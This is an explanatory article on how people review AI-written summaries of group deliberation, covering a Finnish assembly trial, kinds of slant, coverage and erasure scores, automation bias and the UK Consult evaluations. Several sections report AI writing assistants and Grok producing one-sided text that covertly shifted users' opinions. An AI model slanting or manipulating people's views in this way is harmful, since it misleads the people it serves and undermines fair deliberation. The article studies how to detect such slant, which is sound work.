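Members rated the use of AI about as highly at the end of the assembly as at the start. Their rating of its usefulness in the discussions fell from 6.86 after the first meeting to 5.82 after the third, then recovered to 6.71. Their rating of its effect on the quality of discussion similarly fell from 6.51 to 5.71, then rose to 6.00. Neither difference between the first and last ratings was statistically significant. Members also reported less fear of AI after the assembly than before it.

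Jäske and colleagues write that the moderators' views also returned almost to their original level. This is true of the quality of discussion, which the moderators rated 6.6 after the first meeting and 6.0 after the sixth. But their rating of usefulness fell from 8.2 to 3.6 and recovered only to 6.1, so the people who had worked most closely with the model still found it noticeably less useful than they had at first. When asked whether future discussions should use AI more or less, both groups ended near the middle of the scale.

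### How much weight the results can bear

All the members went through the same meetings in the same order, with no random assignment, so any difference between meetings could come from the topic, the experts or fatigue. The moderators' averages are based on nine or ten people, so one or two unhappy moderators can change them a lot. The drop from 7.1 to 2.6 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, especially since the written comments explain it, but smaller differences between moderators' scores mean little.

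A bigger gap for judging human review is that nobody measured a *catch rate*, the share of slanted drafts that a reviewer flags. This would require someone to establish independently which drafts were slanted and then count how many the reviewers noticed. The abstract of *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, a conference paper on the same assembly by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, lists surveys and observations as evidence. These can show that members were dissatisfied and that organisers spotted some omissions, but not how many other omissions went unnoticed.

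The researchers were also evaluating a process they had organised. Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, paid for the AI trial, and the launch slides describe Jäske as both an adviser to Sitra and a researcher at the university. Even so, the researchers are open about the trial's failures and publish ratings that don't flatter the organisers.

Much stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT 4o. A current model might write less bland questions from the same material and would probably follow a request for a 700-word summary. Better models help less when the instructions cause the problem, as the request for recurring themes probably did here.

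### The 2026 student experiment

The same team has since run a randomised experiment, which addresses the first of these weaknesses. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 study in Finland in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. Its 2x2 design creates four conditions by independently varying whether AI is used in learning about the topic and whether it is used in integrating different viewpoints. Surveys before and after the discussion measure what students learned, how their attitudes and trust changed, and how they rate the discussion and its outcome.

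The abstract gives no results. It appears to describe the University of Turku's Student Compass, which took place in the same term on the same topic. According to the university's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass*, 680 students volunteered and the researchers selected 591 to make recommendations on the use of AI in university studies. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) is the event's final report.

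As the abstract describes it, the experiment doesn't test human review, because neither factor varies whether a person checks the model's text or what that person may do about a fault. It could show that students learn less or trust the outcome more when AI integrates their views, but not whether human review would change either result. To test that, researchers could give every group AI-merged text and let a random half of the groups edit it. Independent readers could then count how many of each group's original points, including the awkward ones, remain in the final version.

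## Whether reviewers can see slant in a draft

The Finnish organisers noticed that the model's first set of merged questions had left out the critical ones, but an outsider who read only those nine questions couldn't have known. This kind of slant, *omission*, can remove a reason, a condition or a whole contribution. Other kinds leave traces in the text. *Loaded words* make one side's case sound better or worse than it did in the participants' own words. *Uneven emphasis* gives a side more space or detail than its share of the contributions justifies. *Order* favours a side by putting it where readers will give it more weight, usually at the start.

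### One road charge, two drafts

Suppose a town is considering a charge of £5 a day for driving into the centre. Six residents write to the AI mediator:

- A parent: "I support it. The air outside the primary school is bad."
- A student: "I support it, but only if the money pays for more buses."
- A bus passenger: "I support it. Traffic makes my bus late most mornings."
- A baker: "I oppose it. I start work before the first bus, so I'd pay every day."
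- A shopkeeper: "I oppose it. Many of my customers drive in from the villages."
- A carer: "I haven't decided. I drive my disabled mother to hospital, and carers shouldn't have to pay."

A fair draft might read:

> Three of us support the charge, one of them only if the money pays for more buses. They mention bad air outside the primary school and traffic that makes buses late. Two of us oppose it. One starts work before the first bus and would pay every day, and the other has a shop whose customers drive in from the villages. One of us is undecided and wants an exemption for carers who drive disabled relatives to hospital.

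A slanted draft might read:

> More of us support the charge than oppose it. Children breathe filthy air outside the primary school, and traffic makes buses late. The charge could pay for more buses. Some drivers grumble about the cost.

If the residents have their facts right, every sentence in the slanted draft is true.

| Kind of slant | Where it occurs in the slanted draft | What the draft alone shows | What the contributions add |
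|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | "Filthy" and "grumble" | Both words stand out | Nobody wrote either word |
| Uneven emphasis | Three sentences favour the charge and one mentions objections | The difference in space | Only three of the six support the charge |
| Order | Support comes first and objections last | The order | Supporters outnumber opponents, so the fair draft uses the same order |
| Omission | The shop, the early shift, the carer's exemption and the student's condition are missing | Nothing | All four |

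The student's condition is the most serious loss. The slanted draft mentions more buses as a benefit of the charge, although the student made them a condition of supporting it. Without the student, two residents support the charge and two oppose it, so even the draft's accurate first sentence is misleading. A reviewer who knows the town might expect shopkeepers to object and wonder why the draft doesn't mention them, but she probably wouldn't guess that somebody had asked for an exemption for carers.

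The contributions also help the reviewer judge slant that she can see. If the parent had written "filthy", the word would be a faithful quotation, and the reviewer would need to check whether the draft had also kept the opponents' strong language. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark for framing in news summaries, includes a similar case. A human-written summary reports that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat was sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary describes "a growing scandal". Readers can see that "scandal" is a strong word, but they need to read the article to tell whether it came from the reporter or the model.

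There is less evidence about the order of sentences in a draft. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), one-sided summaries changed readers' attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the results page than in the middle, but position had no such effect on what readers intended to do or which policies they supported. The experiment varied the position of a whole summary, so it is only indirect evidence about order within a draft.

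### How well people spot loaded words

Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of whether people notice loaded words, using statements from news. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, they gave 214 Americans a short explanation of biased language, then had them read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Most groups had a visual aid, such as grey highlighting on the biased words. The researchers then removed the aids and asked everyone to click on the biased words in six new statements about abortion. They compared the clicks with a list compiled by three experienced annotators.

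Participants found 32% of the biased words on the list. Of the words they marked, 76% were on the list, so they missed far more biased words than they wrongly marked. The group that had never had an aid found 25%, compared with 37% for the group that had seen highlights and 38% for the group that had seen a gauge labelled with low, medium and high bias. Training reviewers on marked examples therefore seems worthwhile, though people still missed most of the words afterwards.

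These figures probably understate how often a reviewer would catch a slanted draft, because she doesn't need to find every loaded word. Noticing "grumble" could be enough to make her reread the whole text. Participants also rated statements as more biased overall when a larger share of the words were biased, so a reviewer may sense that a draft is slanted without being able to locate the cause. She could then comment or ask for a new draft, but if she rewrote the text herself, she could easily leave half the slant in place.

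AI drafts may also contain fewer loaded words than their source material. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles. The summaries were substantially less ideologically biased than the articles and expressed less anger and fear, but about one summary sentence in six lacked full support in the articles. In a deliberation, a calmer tone is not always fairer. If the baker is furious about paying to get to work, a draft that records a mild concern about cost weakens his objection.

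### Noticing that a text is one-sided

People often fail to notice that a text argues for only one side, at least when nobody has asked them to check. In an early experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them used a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Raters found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested argued for that side.

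Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued for their own view, compared with 30% when it argued against it. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position by 0.22 standard deviations when it favoured social media and 0.19 when it was critical. These effects are small, and the assistant used GPT-3, which is long out of date. The participants were also writing a post, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for faults.

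*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, who tested newer models and added warnings. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of the control group. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less. A reviewer who only reads drafts is more like the people given the list, so the autocomplete results probably overstate how much a draft would shift her opinions. They are more relevant if she rewrites drafts with the model's help.

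The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance. They told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither step reduced the change in attitudes. This result doesn't show whether a warning helps reviewers notice slant, because the researchers measured whether people changed their minds, and a person can recognise a one-sided argument and still find it persuasive.

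An earlier study gives some reason to think that warnings do help people recognise slant. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system that made mostly positive or mostly negative suggestions. Some recognised the pattern only when the researchers told them about it at the end. Organisers should therefore warn reviewers about slant, but they shouldn't assume that a warning will stop a draft from changing a reviewer's opinion of the road charge.

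### Comparing answers side by side

Comparing answers may make slant easier to see. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and asked them to judge the slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), which reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

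The agreement between parties is good evidence that readers with different politics can see the same slant. But the raters judged where an answer stood in American politics, and had no contributions to compare it against. If five of six residents supported the road charge, a fair draft would lean towards it, and readers might well rate that draft as biased.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. Organisers may want to give an AI mediator the same instruction, but a draft that sounds neutral can still leave out the carer.

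Giving a reviewer several drafts helps little if the prompt causes the slant, as it probably did in Finland. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined the context that the Grok model wrote for posts about abortion and traced its pro-life bias to one guideline in the model's instructions. When the researchers removed that guideline, neither of the two biases they measured remained statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore also receive the mediator's instructions, since these may explain a slant that comparing drafts would not reveal.

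### Why the reviewer's own politics matters

In the 2023 writing experiment, people whose views the assistant supported were a third as likely to notice its imbalance as people who disagreed with it. Hinterreiter and colleagues found a similar effect for individual words. Agreeing with a statement's politics made both liberals and conservatives worse at telling biased words from neutral ones, and it was the strongest predictor of poor detection. The evidence about conservatives is weaker because the sample leaned liberal.

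The researchers suggest that people find familiar phrases from their own side natural. A reviewer who wants the road charge may see "filthy air" as a plain description of the street outside the school. Liberals in the experiment rated statements that matched their politics as more biased overall, even though they found fewer of the biased words. So a reviewer who is aware of her own leanings may still miss the phrases she needs to change.

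A reviewer chosen because she opposes the charge would probably notice more slant, but 70% of the people who disagreed with the writing assistant still didn't report an imbalance. The draft could also influence her even if she disagrees with it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans who talked to a partisan model moved towards its position regardless of their own party.

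An opponent of the charge might also object to the fair draft because it begins with the supporters. The *false-flag rate*, the share of fair drafts that a reviewer flags, therefore matters as much as the catch rate. A reviewer who flagged every draft would catch all the slanted ones, but her flags wouldn't help the organisers tell which drafts were slanted. None of these experiments measured either rate for reviewers of group statements.

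Even trained people disagree about wording, so two reviewers who disagree about "grumble" aren't necessarily being careless. Hinterreiter and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three scored 0.47 together, and the two most experienced scored 0.61. All three marked 119 words as biased. Two of the three marked another 97, which the annotators then settled by discussion.

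Omissions are harder to notice than loaded words, but they may be easier to agree on. Two reviewers with opposite views of the charge can both check whether the draft mentions carers. They may still disagree about whether it should, especially if only one person raised the point among a thousand contributions.

### Whether readers notice missing views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that a missing view may have little effect on how neutral a summary appears. Its researchers trained an automated judge on human ratings and used it to score summaries from 0 to 1. In a case study of two questions, the gap in scores between self-described minorities and everyone else was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the result.

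*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also compares 18 models on ten questions with 300 opinions each. The models' scores differed by only about 0.02 on neutrality, but by 0.05 to 0.1 on the other measures, including how well a summary represented individual opinions. Neutrality meant avoiding biased language and keeping a balanced stance, which a reader can judge without seeing the opinions. A reviewer who chose a model by how neutral its drafts sounded would therefore learn little about whom it left out. The study doesn't directly test whether readers notice omissions, because the human raters compared each summary with their own opinion, not the full set.

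Asking participants whether they feel overlooked doesn't solve this problem. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and fewer than 10% of these came from people who said they were in the minority. One person argued that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, apparently without thinking of this as a minority view. The carer might not think of her request as unusual either.

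People who know the contributions seem best placed to find what is missing. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a team that used AI to turn community feedback into stories. Reviewers revised the list of themes, and then the two authors who knew the feedback best added themes that were "conspicuously missing". This is an anecdote from the researchers' own project, but it shows that the earlier round of review had not been enough.

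Reviewers should also check whether a draft gives a minority too much weight, a problem Tessler and colleagues found in the Habermas Machine's revised statements. A draft with half its length on the carer's exemption would be slanted too, even if the exemption is a good idea.

### Tools that could expose omissions

Software can read all the contributions when a reviewer has no time to, but the evidence is poor for the simplest approach, which is to ask a second language model whether the draft is fair. In the study of 18 models, the ratings of general-purpose models never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. Models can also be slanted when they judge text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only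 2.0% of far-right content.

A narrower tool would check how a draft represents each contribution. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) does this for speakers in parliament by extracting what a summary attributes to each speaker and measuring who is missing or misquoted. Wajdi Zaghouani's proposal for public deliberation, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, combines scores for missing content with links from each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it.

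The scores depend on *similarity*. Software converts each clause and contribution into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A value near 1 indicates very similar meaning. The software then groups related contributions into clusters. *Coverage* measures how well the draft *s* reflects all the clusters. If the clusters' weights add up to 1, it is

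Coverage(*s*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> × max<sub>c in s</sub> sim(*c*, *C*<sub>k</sub>).

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of cluster *C*<sub>k</sub>, and the second term is the highest similarity between any clause *c* in the draft and any contribution in that cluster. Zaghouani recommends flagging a cluster when this value is below 0.7.

*Erasure* measures how much the draft loses of the critiques that somebody has marked as important:

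Erasure(*s*) = Σ<sub>x</sub> sal(*x*) × (1 − max<sub>c in s</sub> sim(*c*, *x*)).

Here *x* is a marked critique and sal(*x*) is its importance. A high coverage score is good and a high erasure score is bad.

The table shows both scores applied to the road charge. The similarity values are invented for illustration, and each resident is a separate cluster with equal weight.

| Contribution | Similarity to the fair draft (invented) | Similarity to the slanted draft (invented) | Flagged in the slanted draft? |
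|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.90 | 0.88 | No |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.80 | No |
| Bus passenger | 0.88 | 0.90 | No |
| Baker | 0.86 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | 0.88 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Carer | 0.90 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Coverage (average) | 0.89 | 0.63 | |

If the facilitator marks the last three contributions as important critiques and gives each an importance of 1, the slanted draft's erasure score is 0.38 + 0.65 + 0.75 = 1.78, compared with 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36 for the fair draft. On these numbers, the fair draft does better on both scores, and the flags show the reviewer three residents whose points are missing or barely present in the slanted draft.

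Similarity scores don't direct her to the student. The slanted draft mentions more buses, so it scores as very similar to the student's contribution even though the condition is gone. Similarity measures are generally better at detecting a missing topic than a missing "only if", which is the omission that does the most damage in this example.

The result also depends on how the software groups people. If it put the baker and the carer together as people who have to drive, one good sentence about early shifts would raise the cluster's similarity above 0.7, even if the draft left out the carer's request. Weighting clusters by size also hides poor coverage of small groups. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 participants in a transport deliberation argue for disability access, and their cluster's similarity is 0.52. Raising it to 0.90 would add about 0.02 to the overall coverage score. He therefore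 adds a separate score for minority clusters and flags weak clusters individually. The flags are more useful to a reviewer than the overall score.

Erasure has a different weakness, which is that somebody must decide which critiques matter. If the facilitator failed to mark the carer's contribution, the same slanted draft would score 1.03 instead of 1.78. Neither score is designed to detect loaded words, and neither would change if the objections were moved to the first line, so reviewers would still have to judge wording, emphasis and order themselves.

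### Tracing clauses to contributions

A reviewer can follow the links between clauses and contributions in both directions. She can check why a clause appears, as the facilitators could in the 2023 policy process, and she can also check which clauses a particular contribution influenced. The second check exposes omissions. For the carer's contribution, it should find no linked clauses.

A clause may resemble a contribution by coincidence, so Zaghouani suggests testing for influence by removing the contribution and having the model write the draft again. If the sentence about dirty air disappears when the parent's contribution is removed, that contribution probably influenced it. If removing the shopkeeper's contribution changes nothing, it probably had no effect on the original draft.

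A reviewer can test whether a contribution influenced a draft by comparing drafts generated with and without it. But a language model can produce different text each time, so the reviewer would need several of each to tell influence from chance. Contributions can also overlap. If two parents had complained about the air, removing either complaint might change nothing, even though the draft reflected both.

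Zaghouani estimates that these removal tests would take 15 minutes for 500 participants and 18 hours for 50,000, and would add 50 to 60% to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. He puts the total computing bill for 500 participants at about $8, so for a facilitator whose group is waiting, time is a bigger obstacle than money.

The paper describes the proposal as a framework without results and says the 0.7 threshold needs checking against human judgments of fair representation. Those judgments may be hard to obtain. Zaghouani wants human raters to reach a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.7, but the experienced annotators in the news experiment reached 0.47 on a different task, marking biased words.

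Even so, the flags could help the facilitator in the high street case, who has fifty contributions and ten minutes. With a list of the eight least represented contributions, she could read those in full before approving the drafts. But if the threshold is wrong, the list will leave out the contribution she needed to read, and she may come to trust the list as readily as she trusts the drafts.

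## Why reviewers approve drafts they should question

A reviewer who can recognise slant and has the contributions in front of her will still pass a slanted draft if she isn't really checking it. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models drafted group statements. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews their work and describes two kinds of mistake. An operator makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and an error of commission when she follows the machine's wrong advice. A facilitator makes the first kind if she overlooks the carer in the road charge example because the draft doesn't mention her, and the second if she accepts "filthy air" because the model wrote it.

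Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, so giving facilitators a page of warnings is unlikely to be enough.

### What makes people stop checking

One cause is divided attention. Operators become complacent mainly when other tasks compete with watching the machine, and facilitators usually have other tasks, as the Finnish moderators did while their groups edited the facts. Giving facilitators fewer tasks would help but wouldn't eliminate the problem. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found that mental load makes automation bias worse, but that the bias also occurs when people have only one task.

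Good drafts also make reviewers more likely to miss problems in later ones, because they build trust. In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, people missed more failures when a system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. This trust is partly reasonable, since if nineteen of the last twenty drafts were fair, the next one probably is too. But reviewers make a mistake when they let that expectation replace reading the draft.

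Faults are also harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A follow-up by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to people needing more evidence before they reported a target, not to a change in their ability to see it. Nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to reading, but if an AI mediator made fewer faults, its reviewer could plausibly miss a larger share of them.

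Time pressure also makes reviewers more likely to approve drafts they should question. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them about software that advises doctors, and listed workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the factors that increase the bias. In their pooled results from several medical experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

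The last cause, fluent prose, has less direct evidence. Outside raters in the 2024 Habermas Machine study found the machine's statements clearer than people's, but a clear statement can still omit somebody's point. A transcript in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) shows how people can accept a fluent answer even when they know enough to question it. Residents of Ravensthorpe, in the Kirklees district of northern England, asked an AI assistant how climate change affected their area. The assistant called Ravensthorpe a suburb, then a rural area, then a village. Nobody objected in the published extract, which omits parts of the conversation. One resident thanked the facilitator who had read the answer out, and the group began to write down concerns about flooding.

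### Two experiments on checking a model's answers

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge a language model that they know to be right most of the time. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants would know the answers already. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. (The paper names GPT-4 as this model in one passage and GPT-3.5 in another.)

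Participants first gave their own answer and said how confident they were in it. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. Everyone questioned the model freely and could then revise their answer. The whole process took about seven minutes per question.

Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. The average probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The odds they gave its answer typically rose about four and a half times when it was right, but still a little more than doubled when it was wrong.

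Reading arguments for both sides made people more cautious about the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong. That accuracy result came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. The gain in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not clear enough to count as an effect. A possible bonus of £6 for good questioning made no significant difference.

The second study gave people far better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4,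 of things to look up to check its answer.

The list of suggestions didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right and people who didn't got 74%, a difference that could be chance. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. That group was too small to support firm conclusions, but its two best members scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others did worse than almost everyone.

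The most worrying result is that participants were more confident in the model's answer after 20 minutes of research than before, even when that answer was wrong. This was also true of a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

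A facilitator can make the same mistake with a draft. She checks the sentence about the school against the parent's contribution, finds that it matches, does the same for the late buses, and grows more confident in the draft each time. But these checks only cover what the draft includes, so they can't reveal that the carer is missing from it.

The comparison is limited because the questions had right answers, which disputes about emphasis often don't, and because a reviewer who has the contributions knows something the participants didn't. This second difference could matter a great deal. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably beaten the model partly by answering what they already knew and deferring on the rest. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which teams of people and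 AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task to begin with. A facilitator who heard the shopkeeper explain his deliveries has that advantage when reviewing what the draft says about deliveries, but not when reviewing what it says about discussions at the other tables.

### Why an approval rate reveals so little

Organisers who try to detect rubber-stamping from approval rates may miss it, because a reviewer who reads the drafts can approve as many as one who doesn't. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 drafts, of which 10 are slanted, and she flags 40% of the slanted drafts and 5% of the fair ones. On average, she flags 4 slanted and 4.5 fair drafts, and approves 91.5% of the total. A second reviewer who flags 8.5% of the drafts at random, without reading them, has the same average approval rate.

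| Average result for 100 drafts | Reviewer who reads the drafts | Reviewer who flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted drafts flagged, out of 10 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Fair drafts flagged, out of 90 | 4.5 | 7.65 |
| Approval rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Slanted drafts that reach the group | 6 | 9.15 |
| Chance of catching no slanted draft | 0.6% | 41% |

The second reviewer rejects 8.5% of flawed drafts and 8.5% of sound ones. He is still rubber-stamping, because his decisions don't depend on whether a draft is sound.

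If *p* is the share of drafts that are slanted, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

Organisers see only the left-hand side, which many combinations of the three numbers on the right can produce. An excellent reviewer who catches 90% of slanted drafts would also approve about 91.5% of all drafts if only 4 in 100 were slanted and she flagged 5% of the fair ones. Organisers can tell these reviewers apart only if somebody knows which drafts were slanted.

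Reviewers may also approve many drafts because the drafts are good. In Kirklees, Spaiser and colleagues held two meetings in April 2026, one with an AI assistant and one without. The 29 participants wrote 42 proposals for local climate action. Two council climate officers and a researcher scored the proposals out of 10 without knowing which meeting had produced them. One officer gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 6.72 for overall quality, compared with 5.13 for the others. Across the three scorers, the AI-assisted proposals scored about 37% higher, mainly because few of them were very weak.

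Blind scoring was a good choice here because it kept the officers from favouring or penalising the AI-assisted proposals. But the residents wrote these proposals themselves with the assistant's help, so they aren't drafts by an AI mediator, and nobody scored them for slant. There was also only one meeting of each kind, so the difference could partly reflect who came. The result does support the modest point that a reviewer who approves most AI-assisted text isn't necessarily being lazy, since the text may be good.

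### How often officials changed Consult's work

The largest body of evidence on officials checking a model's output comes from Consult, the UK government tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. Officials review its work twice. The policy team first edits and approves a list of themes that Consult proposes. Consult then assigns each response to one or more of those themes, and reviewers can check the assignments.

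The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Reviewers saw each response with the themes Consult had assigned already ticked, and could change the ticks before saving. In the main phase, with one reviewer per response, they left 73% of the assignments unchanged. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the unchanged share at 60% for the earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

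The median review took only 19 seconds, but many responses were very short. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take about nine seconds to read, leaving a few more for the list of themes. Reviewers spent longer on longer responses and changed more of them. They also added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. Adding a theme takes more effort than leaving a ticked theme in place, so they were doing some checking. The additions and removals also suggest that Consult missed themes more often than it assigned ones that didn't belong.

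These results don't show how often reviewers catch Consult's mistakes, because the evaluation treats the reviewer's final answer as correct. If Consult made a mistake and the reviewer missed it, the mistake counts as a success for Consult. The Incubator for AI acknowledges that the reviewer may be wrong, and uses agreement between two reviewers as its benchmark. Two reviewers who checked the same response chose identical themes 65% of the time, so the evaluation concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other.

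Comparing the reviewers' agreement with Consult to their agreement with each other favours Consult, because both reviewers started from its answer. If each reviewer independently leaves 73% of the assignments unchanged, both will leave the same assignment unchanged only 53% of the time. Unless they often make identical edits, they will agree with Consult more than with each other, however good or bad its themes are. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, makes a similar comparison for another evaluation. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But the first figure counts a match with either group, while the second counts only matches between the two groups.

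Such scores are hard to interpret, as a batch of responses from a campaign website shows. The evaluation measures agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of themes match exactly and falls with each missing or extra theme. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI describes this as a marked improvement in Consult's performance but doesn't explain it. The score could have risen because Consult's themes were better or because reviewers had begun to edit less.

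The evaluation also doesn't report how often the policy team changed the list of themes, although that is the decision closest to reviewing a draft. A theme missing from the list can't appear in the results, however carefully people check the assignments. Reviewers in the second phase chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of responses, so the list seems to have covered most of what people wrote. This is weaker evidence that it covered rare points, which could easily all fall within that 4.5%.

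The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports how much officials changed the themes drafted by a similar tool. Officials read a random sample of responses to each of 32 questions and then edited the tool's list. They removed or substantially reworded about 9% of its main themes, and about 10% of the themes on the final lists were their additions. On 12 of the questions, they added no main themes. The Department for Transport thinks better models explain the high scores on those questions. It may be right, but the scores would be the same if the officials had stopped looking for missing themes.

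The department also ran a blind test, in which people worked out the themes without seeing the tool's list. Only 50% of the tool's themes matched one of theirs, compared with 91% when officials had started from the tool's list. Bias doesn't account for all of this gap, because the questions differed and a language model judged the matches in the blind test. But the gap was still large within a single consultation about transport strategy. An average of 60% of the tool's themes matched in the blind test on three of its questions, while officials who edited the tool's lists for 19 questions kept 89% of the themes.

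A theme that doesn't match may still be valid, because the tool may have found a real one that people missed or split one of theirs in two. But the gap suggests that officials accept many themes they wouldn't have written themselves. The department calls this risk *anchoring*, or relying too much on the first answer one sees. So even a reviewer who checks every line of an AI draft doesn't end up with the text she would have written alone.

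### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The blind test is a reason to ask the reviewer to write her own summary first. She could spend five minutes listing the main points in the contributions before she opens the draft, then check the draft for each one. The list lets her judge the draft by more than her impression of it, and is particularly useful for finding omissions.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment in which 199 people used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they could see its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so facilitators may not welcome similar obstacles.

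But the value of an early commitment depends on the knowledge behind it. Participants in both of Recchia's studies recorded an answer before they saw or questioned the model, and still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Neither study included a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. But their first answers were close to guesses, and people give up guesses easily. A facilitator who writes her list from the contributions has better reasons to keep it.

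The evidence for *comparing several drafts* is mixed. The closest test is again the first of Recchia's studies, where seeing the case for both answers helped people on the questions the model got wrong. A designer could copy this by having the model write the best criticism of each draft from each side of the debate and showing the reviewer those criticisms with the draft. Four drafts from the same prompt would help the reviewer much less, since they may all leave out the same point.

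*Planting drafts* that the organisers know to be slanted is the only one of these remedies that also measures the problem. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people alert during later stretches when targets were rare. Several other attempts to change people's behaviour had failed. Whether the same kind of practice would help people who review text is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

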